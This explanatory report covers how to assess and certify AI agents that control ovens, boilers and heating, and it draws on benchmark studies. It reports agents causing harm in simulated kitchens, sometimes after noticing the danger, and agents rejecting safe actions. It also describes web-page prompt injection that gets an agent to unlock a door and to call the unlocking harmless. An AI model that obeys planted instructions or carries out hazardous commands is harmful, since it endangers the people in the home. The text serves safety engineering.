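Even a much more accurate model shouldn't have the final say over its own commands. The hazard class is a useful check only if the error that causes a bad command doesn't also make the class wrong. If an agent wrongly believes the oven is empty, it will send the command to turn it on and also classify that command as low hazard. Someone who uses a web page to trick the agent into unlocking the door could just as easily use the page to convince it that unlocking is harmless.

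But an agent could be allowed to raise a class. If it sees a towel through the kitchen camera, treating "oven on" as more dangerous than its fixed class is usually a good idea, and a mistake often only delays dinner. Raising the class is less clearly a good idea for heating during a freeze, when too much caution is itself a hazard.

A different model could help people set the fixed classes beforehand, as long as a qualified person checks its work. Kaya, Bovell and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, found weaknesses in the analyses when ChatGPT and Gemini each carried out STPA alone. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to such tools and finds hazards such as a tampered description that influences the analysis, or a report released with unresolved errors.

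### The same command in a million homes

So far the classes have concerned one home, but a single model may run the heating in a million. Suppose each agent wrongly turns the heating off on one day in 10,000. If the errors are independent, about 100 homes in different places go cold each day, and neighbours and plumbers can cope. If the errors have a common cause, such as an update that makes every agent misread the same weather warning, all million homes go cold together on one day in 10,000. The average is still 100 homes a day, but there aren't enough plumbers, spare heaters or hospital beds for a million cold homes in one night.

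*AURA-Eval* (2026), a framework for assessing agents' actions, separates the intensity of a harm from its scale. Leaking the same password to one person or to a thousand has the same intensity but a different scale. The distinction also holds when few homes are cold, since one cold home doesn't make another colder. Once enough are cold, though, the harm in each home gets worse because help arrives later or not at all.

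A hazard's class can depend on how many houses it affects. If a burst pipe costs $5,000 to repair, one flooded house is negligible on the US military standard's financial scale, but 2,000 flooded houses, at $10 million, are catastrophic.

Turning heaters on can be just as serious. A 2-kilowatt electric heater is a trivial load, but a million draw 2 gigawatts, roughly the output of two large nuclear reactors. If they all start within a few seconds, grid operators have to supply that power almost at once, and may have to cut off whole districts if they can't. This could happen even if the command was safe in every home that received it.

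An engineer who assessed one heater at a time would miss this with any of the usual grades. *Generative AI in Systems Engineering* (Otten, Reis and colleagues, 2026) suggests interpreting "exposure" for language models as the frequency or scale of their use across users, which would at least make the number of homes part of the assessment. But the heater's manufacturer doesn't know how many of its customers use the same agent, and neither do the customers. Only the company that supplies the model or runs the home platform is likely to know, so it would have to assess commands that go to many homes at once.

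## How often do AI agents give unsafe commands?

A hazard class describes how much harm a wrong command could do. To decide how much protection a device needs, engineers must also know how often an agent will give such a command. Researchers have published several measurements since 2025, nearly all from simulated homes. In a benchmark from November 2026, even the best of the capable agents took the dangerous action in about a quarter of the hazardous situations.

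### A robot arm at a kitchen table

Chang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Jump In*, gave twelve models control of a simulated robot arm at a kitchen table. They took most of their hazards from the UK's rating system for unsafe housing and an international guide to child safety in product standards, and added property damage from home-insurance surveys. Of 57 candidate hazards, they kept 17 that the arm could cause and the simulator could represent. They used these to build 91 hazardous scenes, such as closing a microwave door with a cat in its path or putting a box of tissues on a lit burner. None of the tasks could be completed safely, so the only safe behaviour was not to carry them out.

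The test was closed-loop, meaning the agent acted, received new camera images and acted again. After every step, a program checked whether the dangerous arrangement existed. Each agent faced every scene with three wordings of the instruction, for 273 episodes per agent. Across the twelve models, agents caused harm in 37.4% of episodes, refused because of the danger in 27.3%, and failed for some other reason in the rest.

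The table shows seven of the models. The "asked" column gives the share of the same instructions that the model labeled risky when it only had to answer yes or no. The safe tasks are 12 similar scenes with nothing at risk.

| Model | Called risky when asked | Refused | Caused harm | Caused harm, leaving out poisoning | Completed safe tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87.9% | 72.2% | 23.8% | 10.1% | 91.7% |
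| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 72.2% | 26.0% | 7.6% | 75.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 98.9% | 59.3% | 31.1% | 18.7% | 83.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 89.0% | 56.8% | 39.2% | 18.2% | 86.1% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 95.6% | 12.8% | 63.4% | 52.5% | 69.4% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 90.5% | 8.4% | 69.6% | 64.1% | 77.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 92.7% | 3.3% | 2.9% | 4.0% | 8.3% |

When asked, GPT-6 Luna called nearly all the instructions risky, but it caused harm in almost two thirds of episodes when it controlled the robot arm. Vetting an agent by asking it questions about safety will therefore make it seem much safer than it is.

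Qwen3-VL-235B has the lowest harm rate, but only because it can hardly do anything; it completed one safe task in twelve. Chang and colleagues found the same pattern in models that turn camera images directly into arm movements. Extra training on harmless demonstrations raised one such model's completion of safe tasks from 19.4% to 38.9%, and its harm rate from 19.0% to 34.6%. An agent with a low harm rate may therefore cause more harm once it becomes more capable.

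Poisoning accounts for 25 of the 91 scenes and much of the harm. In these scenes the agent puts a closed bottle of medicine or cleaner next to food, or within reach of a baby or a kitten. GPT-6 Astra did so in 94.7% of these episodes, though it never brought a hand, a baby or a pet into contact with something hot. Of Claude Fable 5.2's 71 harmful episodes, 56 were poisoning scenes. Nobody swallows anything in the simulation, and in a real kitchen a parent would often move the bottle in time, so a reader might reasonably count these episodes as less serious. Without them, Claude Fable 5.2's rate of harm falls sharply, to about one episode in thirteen, but that is still far too high for any action that could burn a house down.

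The 11 fire scenes most resemble the towel in the oven. Claude Fable 5.2 caused harm in 18.2% of episodes in those scenes, Gemini 4 Argon in 21.2% and GPT-6 Astra in 24.2%.

The agents might do better in a finished product, because Chang and colleagues set models with adjustable reasoning to "low" and used a standard prompt that didn't mention safety. Adding a reminder that the people and animals in the images were living beings lowered the average harm rate from 37.4% to 30.4%. Having the agent write brief reasoning before acting made almost no difference.

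### Do agents err less when the harm is worse?

CAPSafe, a household benchmark by Farag and colleagues, grades each hazard as low, moderate, high or severe. In one part, nine models read a description of a room and judged whether single actions were safe. Half of the 1,000 actions were unsafe. Gemini 3 Pro caught 99.2% of the unsafe actions but also rejected 22.7% of the safe ones.

The models were generally good at detecting severe hazards, such as metal in a microwave. They did worse on hazards rated high, the next grade down, such as running a microwave with a sponge inside or putting a phone in water. Detection didn't rise steadily with severity.

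In the other part, the models planned 243 whole tasks, such as making breakfast, in homes with an average of 12 hazards each. Every task had a safe plan. Gemini 3 Pro completed 35.8% of tasks safely when given ordinary examples. With examples of safe plans, written guidelines and an instruction to check its plan, it reached 78.2%, the best result of any model. GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 still triggered roughly 15% of the high-severity hazards.

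These models date from 2025 and newer ones may do better, but the poisoning scenes suggest that the pattern persists. Agents seem to respond to how dangerous an action looks, which can differ from how dangerous it is. Holding a hand over a flame looks dangerous, while setting down a closed bottle looks like tidying up. Functional safety requires error rates to fall as severity rises, by a factor of ten for each safety integrity level (SIL), and neither benchmark shows anything close to that.

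CAPSafe's totals also mix serious and trivial hazards. A plan counts as unsafe whether it leaves a burner on, a severe hazard, or a drawer open, a low-severity one. In 62% of Gemini 3 Pro's unsafe tasks, the only hazards were ones the model left behind after finishing.

### The wrong device, time or setting

Most of a household agent's work doesn't involve a cat or a lit burner, but an ordinary mistake can still be dangerous if it involves a hazardous appliance.

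*SimuHome* (Seo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 models on 600 episodes in a simulated home whose devices follow the Matter protocol. GPT-5.1, the strongest model, carried out 86% of feasible explicit commands. Its success rate was 80% when it had to infer what to do from a remark such as "it feels sticky", and between 56% and 72% when it had to schedule something for later. Each of these figures comes from only 50 episodes.

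The researchers also examined the errors of an older model, GPT-4.1. Of its failures on indirect requests, 71% came from choosing the wrong device, sending a wrong command or skipping a step, and only 11% from misunderstanding what the user wanted. Of its scheduling errors, 40% concerned devices and commands, 25% timing and 19% planning. In one case, a user asked it to warm the kitchen with a heat pump, but the kitchen had none, and the model turned on the one in the living room. This mistake is harmless with a heat pump but could start a fire with a radiant heater that has washing draped over it.

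Scheduling is hard partly because the agent gets no useful feedback. If an agent sends an invalid command for immediate execution, it receives an error message and can try again. More than 40% of the successful episodes with explicit commands involved such a recovery. A scheduling tool only confirms that it has stored the request, so an agent that mistakenly schedules the boiler for 6 a.m. instead of 6 p.m. gets the usual confirmation. Prompting GPT-4.1 to review its schedule, before and after it ran, fixed at most 18.5% of failures in one type of scheduling task and none in another.

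*SMH-Bench* (2026) tested 13 models on 1,100 tasks, and an agent fails a task if it disturbs a device it should have left alone. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest success rate, 85.2% overall. It succeeded on 94.0% of simple commands but only 64.0% of tasks that set up a schedule or an automatic rule. Larger homes were also harder. When the same model received a summary of the home at the start, it succeeded on 95.3% of tasks in small homes, with five or six devices on average, and 83.8% in a home with 135 devices.

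These failure rates overstate the danger, because many failures don't move an actuator. DeepSeek-V3.2's most common errors in SMH-Bench were missing or malformed outputs. An empty reply doesn't change an oven's setting, although this means the oven stays on if the user had asked to turn it off.

Agents do much worse when something in the house has already gone wrong. *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez, 2026) compared commands from six models with a list of expected ones. The best score was 89.9% on 250 tasks with several devices, but only 48.6%, give or take 10 points, on 25 failures, including power cuts, sensors that disagreed and threats to life. The test is too small to rank the models, and a sensible response that wasn't on the list would lose marks. Even so, the results suggest that agents are least dependable in situations like a boiler lockout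 during a freeze.

A correct command can also arrive too late. In SimuHome, GPT-5.1 took 109 seconds on average to handle an indirect request that it could fulfil. In one *HomeLoop* task, a pan left on the stove catches fire 170 seconds after the alarm. An agent that slow would have about a minute left before the fire, if it understood the problem on the first try.

### Four causes

An agent may give a hazardous command because it misreads the request, is wrong about the physical state of the home, misjudges what its action will do, or follows a hostile instruction in something it read. A remedy for one of these causes may do nothing for the others.

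Misread requests are the easiest problem to reduce. In *SMH-Bench*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 handled 61.3% of the ambiguous requests when it had to respond at once from a summary of the home, and 91.3% when it could look up rooms and devices as it went. But an agent that understands a request perfectly can still give an unsafe command, such as heating the towel.

An agent's mistakes about what is in the home are harder to fix, especially when the hazard depends on a single detail. In *HomeGuard*, Lu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) edited photographs of real rooms to produce 512 unsafe scenes and 272 safe ones. In a typical pair, the instruction is to heat food, and the microwave contains a metal bowl in one image and a ceramic bowl in the other. Gemini 3 Pro flagged 87.5% of the unsafe scenes, but its explanation matched the actual hazard in only 61.0%. It also wrongly flagged 25.2% of the safe scenes.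 An agent that misidentifies the hazard may move the wrong object and then continue the task with the real hazard still in place.

In 48.7% of the harmful episodes in the robot-arm benchmark, the agent never mentioned the victim or the hazard in its notes. In another 8.7%, it described one of them wrongly, for example by writing that a lit stove was off. The notes are imperfect evidence because they were brief and the agents wrote them after choosing their actions. An agent connected only to an ordinary oven would have less information, since it lacks the two cameras these agents had.

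In cases of poor physical reasoning, the agent has the relevant facts but draws the wrong conclusion from them, so better cameras wouldn't help. In 26.2% of the harmful episodes, the agent correctly noted the victim or hazard but showed no awareness of danger. One agent planned to set an object "just left of the baby". In the remaining 16.3%, the agent noted a danger and went ahead anyway. Episodes of this kind made up 67.6% of Claude Fable 5.2's harmful episodes. For example, it put medicine beside a baby while "staying clear of the baby", which guards against bumping the baby but not against poisoning.

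Hostile instructions are the least well measured of the four. Chang and colleagues reworded the user's own request to make it vaguer or more plausible, which changed the average harm rate by only about three points in either direction, but they didn't test commands planted in the scene. *PromptShield Home* (2026) is more relevant because it tests whether agents can separate a real request from sights, sounds and text that they shouldn't act on. It is a pilot with 19 scenarios, seven of which involve speech that wasn't meant for the agent. Even an agent that got all 19 right could have a true failure rate of nearly 15%. An attack success rate would also mean something different from the other error rates, because an attacker can keep trying and can choose when to do so, such as when the family is asleep.

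### Evidence from real homes

Records of incidents with real equipment would be better evidence than any simulation, but these studies contain none. Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez did connect their agents to a live Home Assistant system, where the agents switched smart lights on and off and wrote working automations. The system combined real devices, such as a smart light, with dummies. The researchers rightly chose to leave out anything critical, so the test has little bearing on ovens and boilers.

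None of these studies looked for accidents in occupied homes, so the lack of recorded accidents isn't evidence of safety. HSE could analyse 34 failures of industrial control systems because somebody had investigated each one, but a family that wakes up to a cold house will probably turn the heating back on without reporting the failure.

### From a benchmark score to a yearly rate

An engineer who wants to protect an oven needs to know how many hazardous commands it will receive in a year, which a benchmark score doesn't provide.

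Benchmarks contain a higher share of hard cases than ordinary use does. All 91 scenes were set up to make a command unsafe, whereas most ovens are empty when somebody turns them on. People also filter out many unsafe requests, since someone who can see a cat in the microwave won't usually ask for the door to be closed. This check is missing when the person is in another room or the agent acts on its own.

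Scores are also calculated per task, and a task may include many commands. In the robot-arm benchmark, one episode could include up to 20 rounds of up to three actions each. In CAPSafe, Gemini 3 Pro's most careful set-up produced hazard-free plans in 84.8% of tasks, and the average task needed about 22 steps. If the hazards were spread evenly over the steps, about one step in 130 would be hazardous, even though about 15% of tasks had a plan with a hazard.

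Finally, agents may behave differently in a simulation. Unless they were told in the prompt that the home was real, agents in the robot-arm benchmark often called the baby a doll and continued the task. The simulator also doesn't simulate heat or breakage, so "harm" there means only that a dangerous arrangement occurred.

A rough yearly estimate needs five numbers:

hazardous commands per year = N × (h × p + (1 − h) × e × d)

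- **N** is the number of commands the agent sends in a year.
- **h** is the share of them sent when doing the obvious thing would be hazardous.
- **p** is the probability that the agent does it anyway.
- **e** is the agent's error rate in ordinary situations.
- **d** is the share of those ordinary errors that are hazardous.

Benchmarks give rough values for p and e only. This example assumes that an agent sends 50 commands a day, or 18,250 a year. It sets p at 26%, based on Claude Fable 5.2's harm rate, and e at 6%, based on Gemini 3.1 Pro's failures on simple commands. It also assumes that one in 1,000 ordinary errors is hazardous. The result then depends on h, which is a guess.

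| Share of commands sent in a hazardous situation (h) | Obvious but hazardous commands | Hazardous ordinary errors | Total per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.05 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4.7 | 1.1 | 5.8 |

In the first two rows, ordinary errors contribute more than the dramatic situations that most safety benchmarks test. The choice of model matters less than the unknown inputs. Replacing Claude Fable 5.2's harm rate with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's would raise the 0.5 in the middle row to 1.3, while a tenfold error in h would raise it to 4.7. An error in d could matter as much, and nobody has measured what share of wrong commands in real homes could hurt someone.

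The company that runs a home platform could count N from its logs, but h would be much harder to measure. Somebody would have to observe a large number of homes, or at least ask people how often they leave things in the oven. The answer would vary a lot between households, so an average of 0.5 a year could mean that every home has one such command every two years, or that one home in a hundred has fifty a year because its owner stores baking trays in the oven.

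The formula also leaves out commands the agent should have sent but didn't, such as turning the heating back on in a freeze. How often this happens depends on how often a home needs such a command, and an agent that sends very few commands could still miss every one that was needed.

A thermostat or a cut-out may stop a hazardous command before it causes an accident, and the yearly rate of such commands helps to set the requirement for that protection. If the totals in the table were divided evenly among five devices, each would receive between 0.2 and 1.2 hazardous commands a year. IEC 61508 switches from PFDavg to PFH at one demand a year, which falls within that range, so an engineer with today's evidence couldn't be sure which measure to use.

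## Can an AI agent earn a safety integrity level?

Suppose a manufacturer replaced the overheat cut-out in a gas boiler with an AI agent that read the water temperature and closed the gas valve before the water boiled. The agent would then perform a safety function, and the manufacturer would have to show that the function met its safety integrity level (SIL). This would require evidence that the rate of dangerous failures was low enough and that the development methods were good enough to keep out systematic faults. A narrow agent that nobody ever changed might meet the failure-rate requirement, at least at the lower levels. For a general-purpose agent, nobody yet knows how to show that the development methods were good enough.

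### The rule of three

Say engineers test the agent on n independent demands and it handles every one correctly. If its true probability of failure on each demand is p, the probability of this perfect record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The engineers then ask how large p could be while still leaving a 5% chance of a perfect record:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

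The rule of three puts the 95% upper bound on the failure rate at about 3/n after n trials with no failures. An agent with a higher failure rate would have had less than a 5% chance of getting through all n trials without a failure. Similarly, t hours without a failure give a bound of about 3/t failures per hour.

The table shows how much failure-free testing it takes to show that an agent is within the upper limit of each SIL.

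| SIL | Demands, if demands are rare | Hours, if demands are frequent or continuous | Time for a single unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 300,000 | 34 years |
| 2 | 300 | 3 million | 340 years |
| 3 | 3,000 | 30 million | 3,400 years |
| 4 | 30,000 | 300 million | 34,000 years |

Two papers from 1993 made the classic case that testing cannot prove very high reliability. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered flight software that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. At that rate, one unit would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure, and 10,000 units running together would take an average of 114 years to produce a failure. They called anything better than 10⁻⁷ failures an hour "ultrareliability". That rate is the boundary between SIL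 2 and SIL 3.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, consider an observer who knows only that a program has run for t₀ hours without failing. For this observer, the probability that the program will run for another t hours without failing is t₀/(t₀ + t). After a year without failure, there is an even chance of a failure within the next year. To have an even chance of a billion more hours without failure, the observer would first have to see the program run for a billion hours without failing.

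Rare demands are much easier to test, because engineers don't have to wait for them. In Butler and Finelli's example, engineers could show that a system receiving one input a day meets the same flight target after 1.3 years of testing, if each test took a tenth of a second. An agent is slower. GPT-5.1 averaged 109 seconds on indirect requests in *SimuHome*, and at that speed one copy could work through 3,000 simulated overheating incidents in about four days.

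Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that cheap computing has made such large simulated tests feasible, but point out that the doubt is then about whether to trust the test equipment and the oracle, which decides whether each test passed. This doubt is serious for agents because those in the robot-arm benchmark often took a simulated baby for a doll.

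The rule of three also applies only when there are no failures. With one failure the bound rises to about 4.7/n, so showing a failure rate below one in 100 takes about 470 demands instead of 300. An agent that failed 6% of the time, as Gemini 3.1 Pro did on simple household commands, would have about one chance in 100 million of getting through 300 demands without a failure. But on failure rate alone, SIL 1, the lowest level, isn't very demanding. It allows nearly one failure in ten when demands are rare, so an agent that failed 6% of the time as a cut-out would meet that figure, and a few hundred tests could show it.

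### Can a million homes do the testing?

The best reply to the 34,000-year figure is that the hours can come from many units. If 34,000 identical units run for a year without a dangerous failure, together they gather the 300 million hours. Butler and Finelli thought that the cost of fault-tolerant systems would rarely allow more than ten copies on test. A software agent costs far less to copy, and a platform with a million homes would gather 300 million hours in under two weeks. The platform could do this without putting anybody at risk by leaving the ordinary cut-outs in place and recording what the agent would have done.

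This argument is good and removes the objection about time, but it works only if the million agents are identical, people keep using them in the same way, their failures are independent, and somebody notices every dangerous failure.

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) notes that test results support a reliability claim only if the tests used the same version of the software. For a language model, Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, includes in the version the model's weights, the standing instructions, the settings for choosing words, the sources it retrieves, the filters, and the routing of requests between servers. Two homes with different tools and differently named devices are therefore not quite running the same agent. When the supplier replaces the model, the evidence has to be collected again from the start. A laboratory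 with one robot arm could never collect enough. A platform with a million homes could do so in two weeks, but every home would be running an unproven model in the meantime.

Littlewood and Strigini explain that fixing a fault may introduce a new one, and that there is no limit to how much worse the new fault could be. They see no way to become confident in the fix except to run the software for a long time again.

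How people use the agent matters as much as the version. In Zhao's example, GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set of reading questions and 55.2% on another, so its estimated reliability depends heavily on the assumed mix of the two. A large fleet gathers hours quickly, but it still has to wait for each season. If a million homes gather their 300 million hours in July, they will have had no frozen pipes, so their record provides almost no evidence about how the agent will handle the first hard frost.

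Independence is also doubtful, because agents that share one model can all fail together. If this happens once a year on average, there is about a 97% chance that it won't happen in a given 300 hours. In that case, the platform would report 300 million hours without a failure and a failure rate low enough for SIL 4, although the true rate in each home was one failure a year, which is too high even for SIL 1.

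The bound grows in inverse proportion to the share of dangerous failures that people notice. If they notice only one in ten, the bound becomes 30/n instead of 3/n, and the SIL that can be claimed drops by one level. Households may not report failures, and automatic checking doesn't fully solve this problem. Zhao notes that a language model judging another can favour longer answers or answers like its own.

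Attackers pose a different problem because they search for inputs that make the agent fail. Once someone finds a sentence that works, it can be used in every home the next day, even if it would occur by accident only once in a billion years of ordinary use. According to the Bureau of Indian Standards' text, inputs crafted to fool one model often fool others, and researchers have fooled models with stickers on physical objects. Hours of ordinary use without a failure, however many, can't show that this risk is below any given limit, so it needs a separate security argument.

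### How prior evidence reduces the testing

The rule of three uses only the test results, while Bayesian methods also include what engineers know before the test begins. The engineers state how confident they are beforehand, then update that confidence with the results. However, a convenient starting assumption can be more optimistic than the evidence justifies. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) address this by asking the assessor for only a little information and assuming the worst about the rest.

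In their method, the assessor is confident to a degree θ that the product meets a strict goal, a failure rate of ε. In the worst case consistent with that belief, a product that misses the goal is only just worse than the acceptable limit p, where testing has most trouble exposing it. After n trials without a failure, the assessor's confidence that the product is within the limit is:

confidence = θ(1 − ε)ⁿ ÷ [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

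Zhao and colleagues applied this to self-driving cars. Their limit was the 2013 fatality rate of human drivers in the United States, about 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, and their strict goal was a rate a hundred times lower. The last column of the table shows the same formula applied to an agent that acts as a boiler's cut-out, with a limit of one failure in 100 demands and a goal of one in 10,000.

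| Confidence beforehand that the product meets the goal | Fatality-free miles needed | Clean demands needed by the boiler agent |
|---|---|---|
| Not used (rule of three) | 275 million | 300 |
| 90% | 69 million | 75 |
| 10% | 476 million | 520 |

This cautious method cuts the testing by three quarters when prior evidence is strong, but requires more testing than the rule of three when it is weak. It also can't support a claim better than the strict goal, however long the test.

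An engineer might get 90% confidence in an agent from its supplier's past record. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that after n successes in n attempts, someone who started with no opinion should put the chance of another success at (n + 1)/(n + 2). Eight releases in a row that met the goal would give 90%, but someone would first have to show that each of them had met it. Zhao and colleagues suggest a better source, a simple safety system that doesn't use machine learning and that engineers can verify by conventional methods. That is sensible, but in the boiler most of the confidence would then come from an ordinary cut-out behind the agent.

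The same study shows how much further driving an update can require. Suppose the first version of a car has driven the necessary 69 million miles, and engineers are 99% sure that the second version is no worse. They need about 19 million more fatality-free miles. If they are only 80% sure, they need about 170 million, far more than the first version needed. The owner of a household agent usually has no basis for being even 80% sure that an update is no worse.

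Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, also found that each additional failure means significantly more testing. When test runs may depend on one another, they found that a perfect record can inspire less confidence than a record with a few failures. This can happen because a long perfect run may be a sign that the tests keep repeating one another.

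### Development measures against systematic failure

A SIL requires prescribed development methods as well as a low failure rate, and the methods are stricter at higher levels. The specification for a conventional cut-out might include the requirement "close the gas valve within two seconds if the water passes 90°C". A programmer turns that requirement into a few lines of code, and a tester checks the code just below and just above 90°C. Anybody can later trace the requirement to the code and its test.

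The Bureau of Indian Standards' text explains why this breaks down with machine learning:

- **There is no prior specification.** The training data takes its place, so there are no separate statements of required behaviour to trace. A language model's training text contains a great deal about boilers, but no part of the trained model corresponds to the 90°C rule.
- **Developers can't separate one behaviour from another.** In ordinary safety software, each hazard has its own countermeasure, and engineers can check each one alone. If developers add training examples to make a model shut off the gas sooner, the change may also affect how it responds to a freeze.
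- **Test coverage is limited.** The structure of an ordinary program partly matches the structure of the problem, which tells testers where to look. A trained network mostly lacks this match, so many standard techniques work poorly or not at all.

A defender of AI could reply that IEC 61508's own methods rest on weak evidence. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini called it "astonishing" that users of the standard still didn't agree on what they could claim about a system built with the practices recommended for a particular SIL. They argue that good practice mainly raises the chance that the software has no faults at all, which is different from showing that it fails less than once in 1,000 demands. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the standard highly recommends statistical testing at SIL 4 but also recognises that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate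 that way.

This criticism of the standard is fair, but it does little to support giving an AI agent a safety integrity level. A reviewer can check a cut-out with twenty lines of code and may reasonably conclude that it has no faults. Nobody could conclude that about a large language model, which is known to make mistakes.

### Would a model that always gave the same answer be easier to certify?

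According to the Bureau of Indian Standards' text, many AI models are deterministic once trained, meaning that exactly the same input gives exactly the same output, and they only seem probabilistic because real-world inputs vary so much. Developers can also remove much of a language model's variation by having it always choose the most probable word. Both points weaken the common objection that language models can't be certified because their output varies.

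That would help a little, because investigators could reproduce a failure and engineers could check that an update hadn't changed the answers to old tests. But they still wouldn't know how the model responds to a sentence they haven't tried. Zhao cites an experiment in which the accuracy of one model, LLaMA-2-13B, differed by up to 76 percentage points between prompt formats with the same meaning. A model that always turns on the right heater for "the kitchen is freezing" might always turn on the wrong one for "it's freezing in the kitchen".

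A thermostat is easy to certify because its behaviour is continuous. If it works at 60°C and at 70°C, it will almost certainly work at 65°C. Littlewood and Strigini note that engineers can't make this assumption about software in general, where one combination of inputs may cause a failure even if all similar combinations are harmless. A mechanical cut-out that trips at 88°C one day and 91°C the next varies a little but is predictable enough for safety purposes. Engineers need to know the limits of what a device will do, and they can't establish those limits just by knowing that it always gives the same output for the same input.

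Deterministic output could even make a fleet more dangerous. If a million identical deterministic agents receive the same misleading weather warning and one responds wrongly, all of them will, whereas agents whose output varies may make the mistake in only some homes.

### Exclude AI, ask for more evidence, or lower the target?

Some engineers would keep AI out of safety functions altogether, and some functional safety standards explicitly forbid it, according to the Bureau of Indian Standards' text. A ban is clearly right for the boiler, because a simple temperature switch does the job better than any agent. It is less clearly right for the towel in the oven, because it would leave that hazard unprotected. A camera with a trained model might recognise the towel, and a detector that misses one towel in ten is better than none.

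Others would allow AI with additional evidence, which is the idea behind class II in ISO/IEC TR 5469. The car industry has developed this approach furthest. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) extends the standards on malfunctions and on systems that work as built but aren't good enough. It states that detailed requirements aren't possible because the uses of AI vary so widely and the technology changes so fast. Instead, each project has to build its own assurance argument, a structured case that the remaining risk is acceptable. The document also covers data from vehicles on the road, regular review of the argument, and new approval after retraining. This flexibility can make assessments less consistent, because engineers may disagree about whether an argument is convincing, whereas they can check a cut-out against a shared rule.

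The National Academies set out a research agenda for machine learning in safety-critical systems, a sign that the methods aren't ready. They explain that a conventional safety case depends on the system operating in conditions similar to those its designers considered. This condition is harder to meet for a household agent than for a car feature, because a car company can restrict the feature to motorways, while the agent's maker can't restrict what people leave in their ovens.

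Zhao proposes a form of claim that suits language models better than a general score. In his example, a customer-service system is accepted for one kind of conversation with a stated group of customers only if the 95% upper bound on its rate of serious failures is below 2.5%. The claim applies to one version of the system and expires after a set period or a large enough change. By the rule of three, supporting it would take about 120 conversations without a serious failure. The threshold is hypothetical, and Zhao presents the method as a research programme. A similar claim about towels in ovens would be useful, but a 2.5% failure rate would only meet SIL 1.

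The remaining option is to accept a weaker target. Littlewood and Strigini allow this, at least early in a system's life, provided people openly treat it as a decision about acceptable risk and don't overstate the technical evidence to justify it.

A planned international standard for AI in cars may be moving in this direction. *China bringt ersten internationalen Standard für KI-Sicherheit im Automobilbereich auf den Weg* (2026), a German-language news report from September, says that Chinese and American experts will jointly lead the work. Li Bo, a senior researcher at China's institute for automotive standards, gave one incident per 10,000 operating hours as the maximum failure rate for autonomous driving. This rate, 10⁻⁴ per hour, is ten times the upper limit for SIL 1.

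This comparison is tentative because the project has only just begun and the number may change. The number also applies to automated driving as a whole, and the standard is supposed to divide it among the AI subsystems. If five subsystems shared it equally, each could fail once in 50,000 hours, which is still twice the SIL 1 limit, but with more than ten, each would be within the limit. Li also didn't say what counts as an incident, whereas PFH counts only dangerous failures. He almost certainly didn't mean fatal crashes, because at an average of 30 miles an hour, one death per 10,000 hours would be about 300 times the rate for human drivers that Zhao and colleagues used.

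The figure would at least be easy to test, because it takes 30,000 hours without a failure, which about 80 cars could gather in a year by driving an hour a day each. In a home, an agent that ran continuously at the same rate would fail about once every 14 months, or 2,400 times a day across a million homes. Most people could accept that for a lamp, but it would be far too often for a boiler's cut-out. IEC 61508 has no SIL for a continuous safety function that fails so frequently.

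## How much independent protection does an agent-controlled device need?

An agent with no SIL can still run a boiler if something else prevents an accident when the agent makes a mistake. Engineers already use ordinary controllers this way. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (2026) recommends treating an agent that controls scientific instruments as "a fallible operator rather than as a safety controller". *Why Protecting the AI Is Not the Same as Protecting the Process* (Koelemij, 2026) draws a similar conclusion from chemical plants, where engineers assume that every operator, controller and sensor will eventually be wrong, so they never make the controller the last protection.

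How much protection the boiler needs depends on how often the agent's mistakes would cause an accident if nothing stopped them, and how often people would tolerate one.

### Layer of protection analysis

Engineers often combine these numbers with layer of protection analysis (LOPA). According to Chambers (2020), in *Comparison of a single initiating event verses a multiple initiating event approach*, an American industry body and several companies, including Dow, developed it in the 1990s. It became the recommended method for British fuel depots after December 2005, when a petrol tank at Buncefield overflowed and the vapour exploded. The basic calculation is a multiplication:

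accidents per year = demands per year × failure probability of layer 1 × failure probability of layer 2 × …

Engineers do this for each cause of the accident and add up the results. *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, the guidance that regulators and industry wrote after Buncefield, also accounts for the chance that conditions allow the accident and the chance that it hurts anyone.

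If the cause is a mistake, the number of demands per year is the number of times someone does the task each year multiplied by the probability of an error each time. In Chambers's example, workers fill a tank 50 times a year and line up the wrong tank 1 time in 200. That makes 0.25 demands a year, or one overflow every four years if nothing else prevents it. The same calculation works for an agent, with commands in place of tank fillings.

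The level of protection should be based on all the causes of a hazard combined. Chambers considers five ways the tank could overflow. Taken one at a time, four call for a SIL 1 shutdown and the fifth needs no SIL, but together they call for SIL 2.

The fuel-storage guidance counts something as a protection layer only if it is effective, independent and auditable. An effective layer detects the danger, decides what to do and acts in time, without help from another layer. A system that only messages the owner's phone when the boiler overheats detects the danger but doesn't do the other two. In the simplest version of the method, an independent layer shares no sensor, valve or person with the cause of the accident or with any other layer.

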